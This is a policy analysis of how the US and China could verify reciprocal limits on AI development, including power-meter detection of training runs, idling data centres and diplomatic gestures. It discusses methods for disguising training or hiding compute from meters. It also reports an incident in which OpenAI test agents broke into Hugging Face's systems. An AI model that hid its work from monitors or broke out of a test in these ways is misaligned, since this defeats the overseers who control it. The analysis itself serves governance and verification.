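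**Workload checks** are meant to establish what the chips did. In the simplest version, the operator records its work, and the checker reruns a random sample on trusted machines to see whether the results match. To stop the operator from altering the records later, its equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment as the work ran. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. Both governments could build and guard a neutral data centre for the comparison, so that neither could read the other's secrets.

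Some of the technology is already on sale in recent Nvidia chips, which support confidential computing. This lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit, in which each side kept its data from the others. He considers the technique good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by China or the United States. He thinks a more robust system would take a few years.

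People may be the best source of evidence for now. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage as the methods that need the least preparation. These methods work best when many people would have to keep the secret. If a company announced a two-month delay and then gave the new model to all its researchers, hundreds of people would know, but if it gave the model only to ten trusted people, perhaps nobody else would.

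A rival could therefore start checking immediately with satellites, spies and whatever power data it can get, and could add inspectors once the initiator admitted them. Reliable workload checks will take longer. Harack and colleagues estimate that, with a concentrated effort, engineers could produce devices outside the chips within months, but that new features inside the chips would take years to reach enough machines. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get round both until researchers solve several open problems.

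### Why power draw alone does not settle the question

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute for a moment, pause to exchange results, and compute again. The cycle takes about a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with it. Serving users draws power less regularly because requests of different lengths arrive at different times. In principle, a fast enough power meter should be able to detect the training cycle.

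Power measurements taken at close range can show whether a processor is training a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on a processor's power supply and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their method distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. They then tried four ways of disguising training as serving. A later paper by three other researchers reports that the method withstood many but not all of the disguises.

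A rival would more realistically have access to a single meter on the cable into the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that two readings a second from such a meter were enough to catch at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest operator would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a whole day's readings reduces that problem.

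They also tested eight ways to hide a run. Only one was much use, and it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, hiding a run this way also required about two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

These results are encouraging for verifying a halt to large training runs, but they come from simulated data. In the simulation, the main job took nine-tenths of the computing power, and a smaller run at a busy site would presumably be harder to find. The meter also relies on detecting a regular rhythm, which some other kinds of work share, so it could mistake them for training. A government would be unwise to base a treaty on these results until somebody repeats the experiment at a working data centre.

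Measuring how much computing took place is harder still. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) start from a simple relation:

P = rF + P₀

The meter records the total power P, which is the number of operations per second, F, times the energy per operation, r, plus the power for everything else, including cooling, P₀. The rival sees only P. The operator can change r, because the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved.

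Suppose a machine draws 100 units of power, 20 of which go to overheads. It does 80 operations a second if each takes one unit of energy and 160 if each takes half a unit, but the meter reading is the same. An operator could declare one kind of work, do it with less energy than the rival expects, and use the rest for something else.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading cannot rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared format, which is possible because the hidden work may use a faster format. That worst case may be unattainable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41% of capacity. The figure fell to about 6%, still a lot of computing at the largest sites, when the checker could repeat the declared work and had other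 information about how the chips were running.

Even a perfect power meter would not help enforce a cap on AI-run research. An agent writing code for a better model and one writing code for a shopping website are both trained models answering requests. They differ in the content of their work, which does not affect power draw in a way that a meter could reliably detect.

### Idling one very large site for sixty days

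Suppose the American government persuaded the owner of a very large AI data centre (946 megawatts at full load) to idle it for 60 days, and told Beijing in advance.

At full load, the site would have used about 1.4 million megawatt-hours in that time. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site has about 470,000 chips. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is plausible for a recent chip, the site would have done about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, roughly 2,500 times the largest training run Scher and colleagues would allow.

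The owner's loss would be easy to believe. If the chips cost no more than H100s did in 2025 and last five years, leaving them idle for two months would waste nearly half a billion dollars of their value, not counting lost revenue. Harack and colleagues mention switching off compute as a possible limit but set it aside as too damaging to a country's AI industry. But they were considering a lasting, nationwide rule, and shutting down one site for two months would be a much smaller sacrifice.

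Beijing could confirm much about a data center shutdown from outside the site. Satellites would show that the cooling equipment and any on-site generators had gone cold. Grid data, where available, would show a sudden drop in demand. A trusted meter on the incoming cables would provide better evidence, and inspectors could check that nobody had removed the chips.

An idle site is also the easiest kind to check with a power meter. Much of the uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues describe comes from variation in how much energy honest work uses. With no declared work, only the overheads are uncertain, though they could still be large if the owner left the machines on standby. A standby load of 100 megawatts, for example, might conceal a substantial amount of computing. The initiator would do better to switch the chips off completely, so that any large reading would indicate a breach, even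 though restarting would take longer.

Beijing could not confirm that the company had slowed its research. Suppose the company has 2,000 megawatts of computing, all in use, with 600 devoted to AI-run research. Idling 946 megawatts leaves 1,054. The company could move all 600 megawatts of research to the remaining sites and cut everything else from 1,400 megawatts to 454. Customers would suffer badly, but AI acceleration would continue as before. The meters at the remaining sites would record nothing unusual, because those sites were already running at full power.

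The company could also rent computing or bring new chips into service. If its capacity grew at the rate that Goldstein gives for the world, it would add the equivalent of about 500 megawatts of its existing chips during the 60 days, more than half of what it had switched off. So besides idling a site, the company would at least have to stop adding computing capacity, whether owned or rented.

The example is still useful to an initiator because it shows a suspicious rival that the government is willing to let a company lose money to support its warning, and the owner can restart within days or weeks. But presenting it as a way to slow AI acceleration would be dishonest unless the company also limited what its remaining chips did.

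### Whether the most direct limits are the hardest to see

On the whole, the limits that act most directly on AI acceleration are the hardest to see from outside. The cap on research agents and the delay before internal use have the most direct effect, and both are almost invisible to outsiders. A standstill is the easiest to see but the slowest to have any effect, and the training halt falls in between on both counts. This is because outsiders can observe how much computing a country has, but AI acceleration depends on how companies use it.

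Verification also depends on the size of the activity. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A thousand A100s, an older chip, would reach 10^24 operations in about three months at 40% of their peak speed. Scher and colleagues' limit is therefore near or below the smallest activity that these methods could reliably detect. A halt that applied only to runs a thousand times larger would be much easier to verify. Research agents can do useful work on far fewer chips than either size of run would need.

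There are exceptions to the pattern. The METR employees inside Anthropic have access to internal tools, so they may be able to find out which model its researchers use and how much computing its agents get. That could make the delay and the cap easier for them to check than a secret training run at a site they had never heard of. The obstacle is then political, because Beijing would have to believe American evaluators invited by an American company, or send its own people. CCTV's suggestion of third-party audits and joint testing at least leaves room to discuss that.

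An initiator could also combine a limit that slows research with one that its rival can see. It might delay a company's internal use of its next model and idle a large site at the same time. The idle site would not prove that the company was observing the delay, but the government would lose the use of the site even if the delay were a deception. Beijing might reasonably take the delay more seriously for that reason.

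The conflict between directness and visibility may also ease as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic, as quoted by Goldstein, expects that if AI could build its own successors, progress would be "determined entirely by the availability of compute". Limits on chips and data centres would then directly affect the speed of AI acceleration. But by then a few weeks might matter a great deal, and a government that had waited for compute limits to become more effective would have little time to negotiate them.

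| Limit | Can the rival see it? | Time to undo | Cost to the initiator | Can the rival match it? | Effect on AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training above a stated compute | Partly; better for very large runs and with trusted meters | Days | High if the line is low | Yes, but a high line may cost it nothing | Moderate and delayed; existing models continue |
| Cap on compute for AI research agents | Hardly, without access to the content of the work | Minutes | High if AI causes most of the speed-up | Yes, if both sides can agree on a definition | Direct |
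| Delay before internal use | Hardly from outside; better through staff or resident evaluators | Minutes | Moderate; higher for the leader | Yes, day for day | Direct, but partial |
| Standstill on new data-centre capacity | Largely, by satellite; less so for chips added to existing buildings | Months, or days if only the switch-on waits | High, and rising with time | Difficult for China under chip controls | Small at first; larger as research becomes automated |
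| One large site idled for 60 days | Yes, at that site | Days to weeks | Perhaps half a billion dollars in chip life, plus lost business | Yes, in proportion to its capacity | Possibly none, if the company moves its research |

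## Gestures that leave the pace of development unchanged

A government that is not ready to slow its own laboratories could take a smaller step first by telling its rival more, letting it see more, or promising not to use AI in certain ways. None of these gestures passes the last of the five tests for a limit, because AI systems would do as much research as before. Most do better on the other tests, because they require little sacrifice and a country with fewer advanced chips could match them.

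### What the initiator could disclose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials begin their September talks with China by giving a technical briefing on the breach and taking questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

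Chinese officials could already read much about the breach. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A briefing would let them ask about details the published reports left out, such as which safeguard failed first. It would also make the danger concrete without revealing how AI speeds up research. But it would support a warning about AI acceleration only indirectly, because an agent that can break out of a test may not be good at building its successor.

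The agents' methods would be the most dangerous details to leak, because someone might copy them. OpenAI could withhold those details until the affected companies had fixed their systems. Its lawyers might want to withhold much more, because several state attorneys general are investigating the company.

China could match the briefing with one on an accident of its own. If it claimed to have had none, it could describe a near miss or a worrying test result. The two sides would also need a way to compare accidents. Colin Kahl, replying to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, suggests that the United States and China draw up a common classification of AI failures and incidents. He and Sisson belong to a group of American and Chinese specialists who meet unofficially to discuss AI and national security.

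The initiator could also publish its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and control (preventing harm when they do not). The Center for American Progress wants both countries to commit to this, but argues that it may be worthwhile even if only one does. In its view, a better way to control AI gives no lasting competitive advantage, and keeping one secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a model nobody can control. If only the United States published, Chinese developers could still use the work, and because many of their models are free to download, people elsewhere would benefit too.

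The argument is persuasive for research that is useful only for safety, but much alignment research has other uses. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to follow the developer's rules and also makes it more useful to customers. A full account of how a company monitors its agents could also help someone evade the monitoring. The Center would share only alignment and control research, because it fears that China would appropriate other American technology, but somebody would still have to decide which papers qualified.

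China could match this step by publishing comparable work. Outside researchers could test the methods, so they would soon notice if either side published only work it considered worthless.

### Advance notice and access to evaluators' findings

Some governments already notify each other of missile tests so that nobody mistakes one for an attack. In 2023, Russia had such agreements with both the United States and China, but the United States and China had none with each other, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, suggested that China could notify the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. Kahl would extend notification to military exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and have each side share the safety lessons afterwards.

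An initiator could give advance notice of its largest training runs, including their size, site and starting date. The rival would have less reason to fear a surprise, and could compare each notice with satellite images or readings from a power meter both sides had agreed to use. The rival would not learn what the new model could do or how much of the development work AI had done. Spies and saboteurs would learn where and when each run would take place, and competitors would know roughly when to expect a new product. The initiator could reduce these risks by naming only a region and a month, but the notice would then be harder to check.

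China could announce its own training runs above the same size. If its companies had none that large, it would have nothing to announce, so each country might do better to give notice of its three largest runs of the year.

Beijing can already read what METR publishes about Anthropic. The initiator could also show Beijing fuller findings or let Chinese experts question the evaluators. Beijing would then have an estimate of the pace of development that did not come from the initiator's officials. But the passages that Anthropic redacted might help Chinese developers speed up, and evaluators also find weaknesses that a hostile reader could exploit before anyone fixes them. Kahl warns that fear of espionage can deter governments from such arrangements altogether. For military AI, he suggests that governments exchange testing principles and descriptions of procedures, but not code.

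Beijing could match this step by admitting evaluators to a leading Chinese developer and letting Washington read their findings. The evaluators need not be American, but they would need to be free to report embarrassing results.

### Promises about how AI will be used

If an AI system launched a military cyber operation, the other government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. American and Chinese security experts have proposed human control over consequential cyberattacks. The government making the first gesture could also promise never to aim AI-run attacks at named civilian systems, such as hospitals, water supplies and power grids.

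The rival would gain a standard to hold the initiator to, but it could detect a breach only after an attack, and only if it could show who was responsible. The list would be safer if it used broad categories. If it named particular power stations, Chinese officials might conclude that American agencies had studied them, and anything missing from it might look like a permitted target.

In return, Washington would want Beijing to renounce cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden complained about such attacks when the two met in Lima in November 2024. Beijing might find it awkward to renounce attacks that it does not admit to. The promise also would not cover accidents like the Hugging Face breach, so each side would need a quick way to tell the other that an agent had acted without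 orders.

The initiator could also have its companies write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest this and note that the United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would train their models to follow the principle and so refuse to help subjugate another country.

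Hardly anything secret could leak, because the specification would be public. Chinese officials could read it and test the public version of the model, but they would learn little about any military version. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo that training. Patell and Guest therefore see the clause as a signal of American intentions, and think the signal would be stronger if the government made the clause hard to remove. They are wary of building AI that could never escape such a principle, because someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

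Chinese developers could copy the clause within days, but the two governments might interpret it differently. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, while Washington opposes either side changing the island's status unilaterally.

The last of these promises is to leave certain military decisions to humans. If the rival believed the promise, it would have less reason to fear that a faulty machine could start a war, and the initiator could make it without revealing how its weapons work. The rival could match it by making the same promise about its own forces. The United States and China have already exchanged such promises twice. The understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November 2026 does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Their earlier promise on nuclear weapons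 has a published text, and its history shows how long even an easy commitment can take.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

On 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did not make it conditional on Russia or China doing the same.

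Hopes for a joint statement with China were high before Biden met Xi in California in November 2023. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that they don't want AI in control of nuclear weapons. But the summit produced only an agreement to hold government talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called modest. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* called the result unsurprising, partly because the two governments seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had also already made its own commitment, so it had little new to offer in exchange for one from China.

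On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement (The Japan Times, 2024). The first formal US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva that month but apparently did not cover nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

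The joint statement came more than 27 months after the Western promise and six and a half months after Dean's invitation. Sullivan told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that the negotiations took nearly a year, but in an essay published by Arab News he wrote that they took more than a year. He explains in the essay that China is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so Beijing would be separating itself from Moscow by agreeing to talks.

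Biden and Xi agreed to less than the Western governments had promised in 2022. The earlier promise also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, whereas Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that draws on reporting by The New York Times, Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces find and destroy China's missiles, and that it could speed up American decisions in a crisis and leave China less time to react. The narrower wording matters because both dangers would remain even if a human made every final decision.

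Actualno reports that no formal talks on the subject followed. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds no agreed definitions and no active discussions among the main nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the group that includes Kahl and Sisson, warns that in many systems the human does little more than give formal approval. He thinks governments should have to show that their control is real. Kahl would also have each side promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

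The commitment has survived a change of American president. The Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026, and China called for human control of weapons systems in its November 2025 arms control white paper. That is mildly reassuring to a rival that worries about what the next president will do, but the commitment is easy to keep because it requires no sacrifice.

As in Osgood's procedure, the United States committed itself publicly, invited China to do the same and kept its promise while it waited. But neither government gave up anything it had shown any sign of wanting, so the case provides little evidence of how China would respond to a real sacrifice. The wait would also matter more in an AI race. If new models keep appearing every four months, companies will release about seven during a wait this long.

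### Easing one restriction

An initiator could also relax one of its limits on exporting or renting out advanced chips. Unlike the other gestures, this would give the rival something it could use to build AI. That could speed up Chinese development, which would fit badly with a warning that AI is advancing dangerously fast.

Trump took a step of this kind in late 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, although he did not present it as part of a reciprocal programme. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. Beijing may also be reluctant to depend on a supplier whose government can change the rules, as Washington did again that month for chips in overseas data centres.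 A government offering a concession should find out whether its rival wants it before counting on a response.

A buyer could pass the chips to the military. Washington could then stop further sales but could not recover the chips Nvidia had already delivered. Remote access is easier to end, because if a Chinese company rented chips in a third country, the data centre's owner could cut it off. The company would still keep any model it had already trained. Congress is considering a bill to restrict remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), so it may be politically harder to offer than chip sales.

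China could respond by relaxing one of its own restrictions. For example, it could postpone the export controls it has announced for 29 December on some types of robot.

### What the initiator can take back

Under Osgood's ninth rule, the initiator should cancel any advantage that the rival gains by exploiting a step. Disclosures are not reversible in Osgood's sense, because the initiator cannot take back information. If Chinese engineers used a published control method to make military AI more reliable, American researchers could stop publishing, but they could not withdraw what the engineers had learned.

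The initiator can stop sending notices, withdraw access and reimpose a restriction it has relaxed, but the rival keeps whatever it has already received. Some of that information quickly loses its value. The date of a training run has little use once the run is over, and a security weakness matters much less after the company has fixed it. But a method for controlling AI may stay useful for years. An initiator that doubts its rival would do better to start with information that will soon be out of date.

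| Gesture | Can the rival see it? | Can the initiator undo it? | Cost to the initiator | Can the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on an accident | Yes, but not what the initiator leaves out | No | Embarrassment and legal risk | Yes, if it admits to an accident |
| Publishing safety research | Yes | No | Low, if the work has no other use | Yes |
| Notice of large training runs | Partly, with satellites and meters | Yes, for future runs | Some secrecy about sites and products | Yes, if the threshold suits both |
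| Sharing evaluators' findings | Yes, apart from redactions | Yes, for future findings | Moderate to high, depending on the detail | Yes, if it admits independent evaluators |
| Human control of major military decisions | Hardly | Yes, by revoking the promise | Low unless the promise is precise | Yes; China has done so for nuclear use |
| No AI-run attacks on named civilian systems | Only breaches, if it can trace them | Yes, by revoking the promise | Some military options | Yes, though neither side could easily check |
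| Sovereignty in model specifications | The text, but not every model | Yes | Low | Yes, but it may define sovereignty differently |
| Easing an export or access restriction | Yes | Future sales and access only | Part of its lead in computing | Yes, with a restriction of its own |

### Whether cheap gestures are worth making

A sceptic would call most of this cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up, which therefore reveal little about its intentions. Suppose the rival's trust starts at 0.3, and that a trustworthy government would always make any one of these gestures while a hostile one would make it nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, one gesture raises trust only to 0.32. Even if a hostile government decided on each gesture separately, all eight together would raise trust only to just under 0.50, slightly too low for cooperation in a single round of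 Kydd's game.

Publishing safety research may make the world safer, but it likewise does little to show that the publisher can be trusted with a lead. If publishing benefits the publisher even when its rival gives nothing back, a hostile government also has reason to publish, since it too would suffer if somebody else lost control of an AI.

Defenders of small gestures can reply that a first step does not have to prove good intentions. Osgood wanted early steps to carry little risk, and Etzioni accepted symbolic ones. Patell and Guest accept that diplomatic assurances are weak evidence, but they still think regular contact gives governments the channels they need to negotiate more demanding commitments and a way to find out whether the other side believes them. A notice of a training run, for example, lets the rival check one small announcement before it has to rely on a large one. If the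 rival will not match even a step that requires almost no sacrifice, the initiator learns this while giving up little itself.

This reply is convincing only if steps that require greater sacrifice follow. The two governments held no formal talks on carrying out the 2024 nuclear statement, and an initiator that stopped at gestures could get the same result. It would also weaken its own warning, because the rival could reasonably ask why a government that feared AI acceleration had done nothing to slow it. Briefings and safety research may be worth offering anyway, since they can reduce accidents whether or not the rival trusts the initiator. But the initiator shouldn't present them as restraint or expect the rival to slow down in return.

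## Wording the offer and running the sequence

When the initiator announces its limit, officials in the rival's capital will look for a trick. The closest thing to a model for the announcement is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei began with his evidence that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He then committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, a step it would take alone, and set out two larger steps that needed other companies and governments. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. A government would also need to set a date by which others should answer and a condition for ending its own commitment, neither of which Amodei included in his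 outline of the steps.

### What the announcement has to contain

1. The evidence behind the warning, including whatever points the other way. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic has doubled its pace, but IFP, a Washington policy institute, notes that independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Chinese scientists can read the same benchmarks, and a warning that left them out would look like propaganda.
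2. The limit and its dates. The initiator should name the site or the size of training run, and the first and last day. A promise to "slow down responsibly" gives the rival nothing to check.
3. What counts as a matching step. Osgood would leave the reply to the rival, but the two governments could then quarrel over whether it was a reply at all. A short list of acceptable steps, with room for the rival to propose another, makes that less likely.
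4. The next step promised. The rival should know exactly what it will get for matching, and when.
5. The conditions for resuming. These include the date on which the limit ends and anything that would end it sooner. IFP recommends "if-then" thresholds of this kind, which officials and companies would agree before they need them.
6. What the initiator is not giving up. Listing this reassures people at home, and it stops the rival from later calling ordinary work a breach.

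The third item needs the most care, because a high ceiling on training may not restrict anyone in China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 5 × 10^26 operations for the American model Grok 4 and about 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It labels both figures speculative, but if they are roughly right, a ceiling of 10^26 would have ruled out Grok 4 and allowed Qwen3-Max. The list should therefore include a step that would also set China back, such as idling the same share of each company's computing.

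An American announcement might read as follows. The wording is invented.

> "Independent evaluators believe that AI has roughly doubled the pace of development at one American company, though other measurements show no change. We take the risk seriously enough to act now. From 1 February to 1 April 2027, our leading AI companies will start no training run above 10^26 operations and switch on no new data-centre capacity, and one of them will idle its largest site. We invite China to idle a comparable share of one company's computing, or to propose another step, by 15 March. If China does either, we will extend these limits for 60 days and add another. Otherwise, they will end on 1 April, and our invitation will stay open. We will end the limits sooner if another country uses them to prepare an attack. Existing models will stay in service, and our cyber defences and existing export controls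 will not change."

Beijing would dislike the last sentence, but leaving it out would only postpone the argument. New export controls in the same week, or a list of conditions that looked final, would do more harm. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the coordination Amodei proposed a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

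### A term that lapses or one that somebody has to break

With a fixed term, the companies can resume on 2 April without anyone breaking a promise, so the rival has less reason to see the resumption as the start of a sprint. The initiator also knows the most it can lose. But the rival can wait for the date to pass. The gesture is also weaker evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government would limit itself for 60 days more readily than indefinitely.

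Kennedy's pledge of June 1963 had no end date. An open-ended pledge is stronger because a government has to end it publicly and take the blame. It also gives the rival no expiry date to wait for. Kennedy could leave the term open because each further day without atmospheric tests did little to set him back. A limit on AI development sets the initiator back further every day, so an initiator that received no answer would eventually have to break it, and the rival would not be expecting it.

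Promises that are easy to keep, such as admitting evaluators or leaving certain military decisions to humans, can be open-ended. Limits on training and research should have a fixed term, and the initiator should set a date shortly before they expire to announce whether it will renew them. Ten days' notice would be enough to avoid a surprise like the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in 1961.

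### Three rounds and four kinds of reply

The measures and dates below are illustrative. The first round uses limits that outsiders can partly see. Later rounds move towards direct limits on AI-run research, which each side could check only with the other's help.

| Round | Dates in 2027 | The initiator's limit | What it asks of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February–1 April (60 days) | No training run above 10^26 operations, no new capacity, one large site idle | A comparable share of one company's computing idled, or another agreed step |
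| 2 | 2 April–31 May (60 days) | Round 1 continues; companies wait 60 days before using any new model internally | The same delay, and a trusted power meter at one idle site on each side |
| 3 | 1 June–29 August (90 days) | Round 2 continues; research agents get half the computing they had in January | The same proportional cut, with evaluators whom both sides accept |

Suppose Beijing idles a comparable site on 10 March and satellite images confirm it. Washington should acknowledge the step within days and begin the second round on 2 April, as promised. If it asked for another concession first, Chinese officials would learn that they gain nothing by matching.

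A partial match is more likely, given Joshua Goldstein's finding that states tend to return less than they receive. Beijing might idle a smaller site for 30 days and refuse to discuss meters. Washington could then extend the first round by 30 days, to 1 May, thank Beijing for what it did, and explain what is still missing for the second round. It should probably do this only once, or Beijing will learn that it can get a full concession in return for a partial one.

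If China hasn't replied by 15 March, the limits lapse on 1 April and the invitation stays open. Washington could promise to restart the first round within two weeks if China takes a listed step by the end of September, which allows for a bureaucracy that needs months to decide. Osgood would advise more patience. Washington may be able to repeat the first round once at the same size, but Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium lasted a year and a half, and few AI leads would survive a halt that long. Washington should also ask privately whether the silence means a refusal.

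Under Osgood's ninth rule, a country should respond narrowly if its rival exploits its restraint. If a Chinese company used the pause to start a training run far larger than any before it, Washington could lift its own ceiling on training and leave its other limits in place until 1 April. Punishing China more widely could backfire. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, warns in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing can restrict rare earth exports, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

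An ambiguous breach is harder to handle. Suppose that in the second round the meter at China's idle site shows 80 megawatts for two days. The cause could be maintenance, a faulty meter or a secret training run. Within a day, Washington could privately ask Beijing for an explanation. It could request a visit within ten days and keep its own limits in force meanwhile. If no explanation came, it could publish the readings and decline to renew. It would need the same procedure for its own side, because an American company might break the limit without telling the government. Washington would do better to report that breach itself than to let Beijing discover it.

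### What sixty days does to a lead

Let m be the initiator's current pace as a multiple of the ordinary pace it had before AI contributed much. If the initiator alone halts completely for d days, it forgoes m × d days of ordinary progress. If AI has raised the pace to 1.5 times the ordinary one, a 60-day halt forgoes 90 days of ordinary progress. That is the upper limit for a 60-day first round, which would forgo only 30 days if it stopped a third of the companies' progress.

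The initiator's existing lead shrinks by less than the progress it gives up, because some of that progress would have widened the lead. The table starts from a lead of 210 days, about seven months, and assumes that the rival moves at the ordinary pace.

| Initiator's pace (m) | Progress forgone in 60 days | Lead if it had carried on | Lead after a complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 210 days | 150 days |
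| 1.5 | 90 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| 2 | 120 days | 270 days | 150 days |

If the initiator resumes work at 1.5 times the rival's pace, it recovers the 60 days lost to the halt in 120 days. At twice the rival's pace it needs 60 days, and without acceleration it never recovers them. The initiator loses more of its lead if AI has also sped up the rival. At 1.5 times the ordinary pace, the rival would make 90 days of ordinary progress during the halt, leaving the initiator 120 days ahead. The rival could close that gap in 80 days if the initiator made no further progress.

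Nobody knows the right value of m for the United States as a whole. METR's estimate of about 2 concerns one company, and the benchmarks that IFP cites are consistent with 1.

The size of the lead is also uncertain, partly because people measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. An initiator needs to know the forward-looking gap, but published estimates usually give the backward-looking one because it doesn't require a forecast.

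Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements of the American lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Epoch AI understates the lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest figure and says the gap has narrowed from an earlier 12 to 14 months despite American chip controls.

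| Source | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Scores on an index of many benchmarks since 2023, by date of public release |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Age of the American scores that the best Chinese models now equal, across dozens of tests |
| US–UK assessment, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | About 6 months | Cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 |
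| David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours | 6 to 9 months | His own judgement of the overall lead |
| ChinaTalk | About 2 months more than Epoch AI's figure | The public gap plus the time American companies hold models back |
| Asia Society | 2 to 3 months | The gap between the two countries' frontier models |

A complete 60-day halt would use up a little under a third of a seven-month lead, or most or all of a two- to three-month lead. Most estimates based on tests are close to six or seven months, so the low estimate is probably too pessimistic. An initiator that took the low estimate seriously would still want a shorter or more limited first round.

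### Why a follower may slow down too

The table of pauses is based on the assumption that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk disputes this for China, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. Their best-known shortcut is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges used for distillation, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. Followers can also wait for training data to get cheaper, hire people who know the leader's methods, or work out a new technique from what the leader publishes. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release.

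IFP has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies, ChinaTalk reports. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation seems to close about half of that gap, though the evidence for this is thin because it comes largely from DeepSeek's experiments with one model. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* similarly argues that a steady lag of a few months looks more like copying than independent invention. The institute is making a case against China's developers, but the regular lag does need some explanation.

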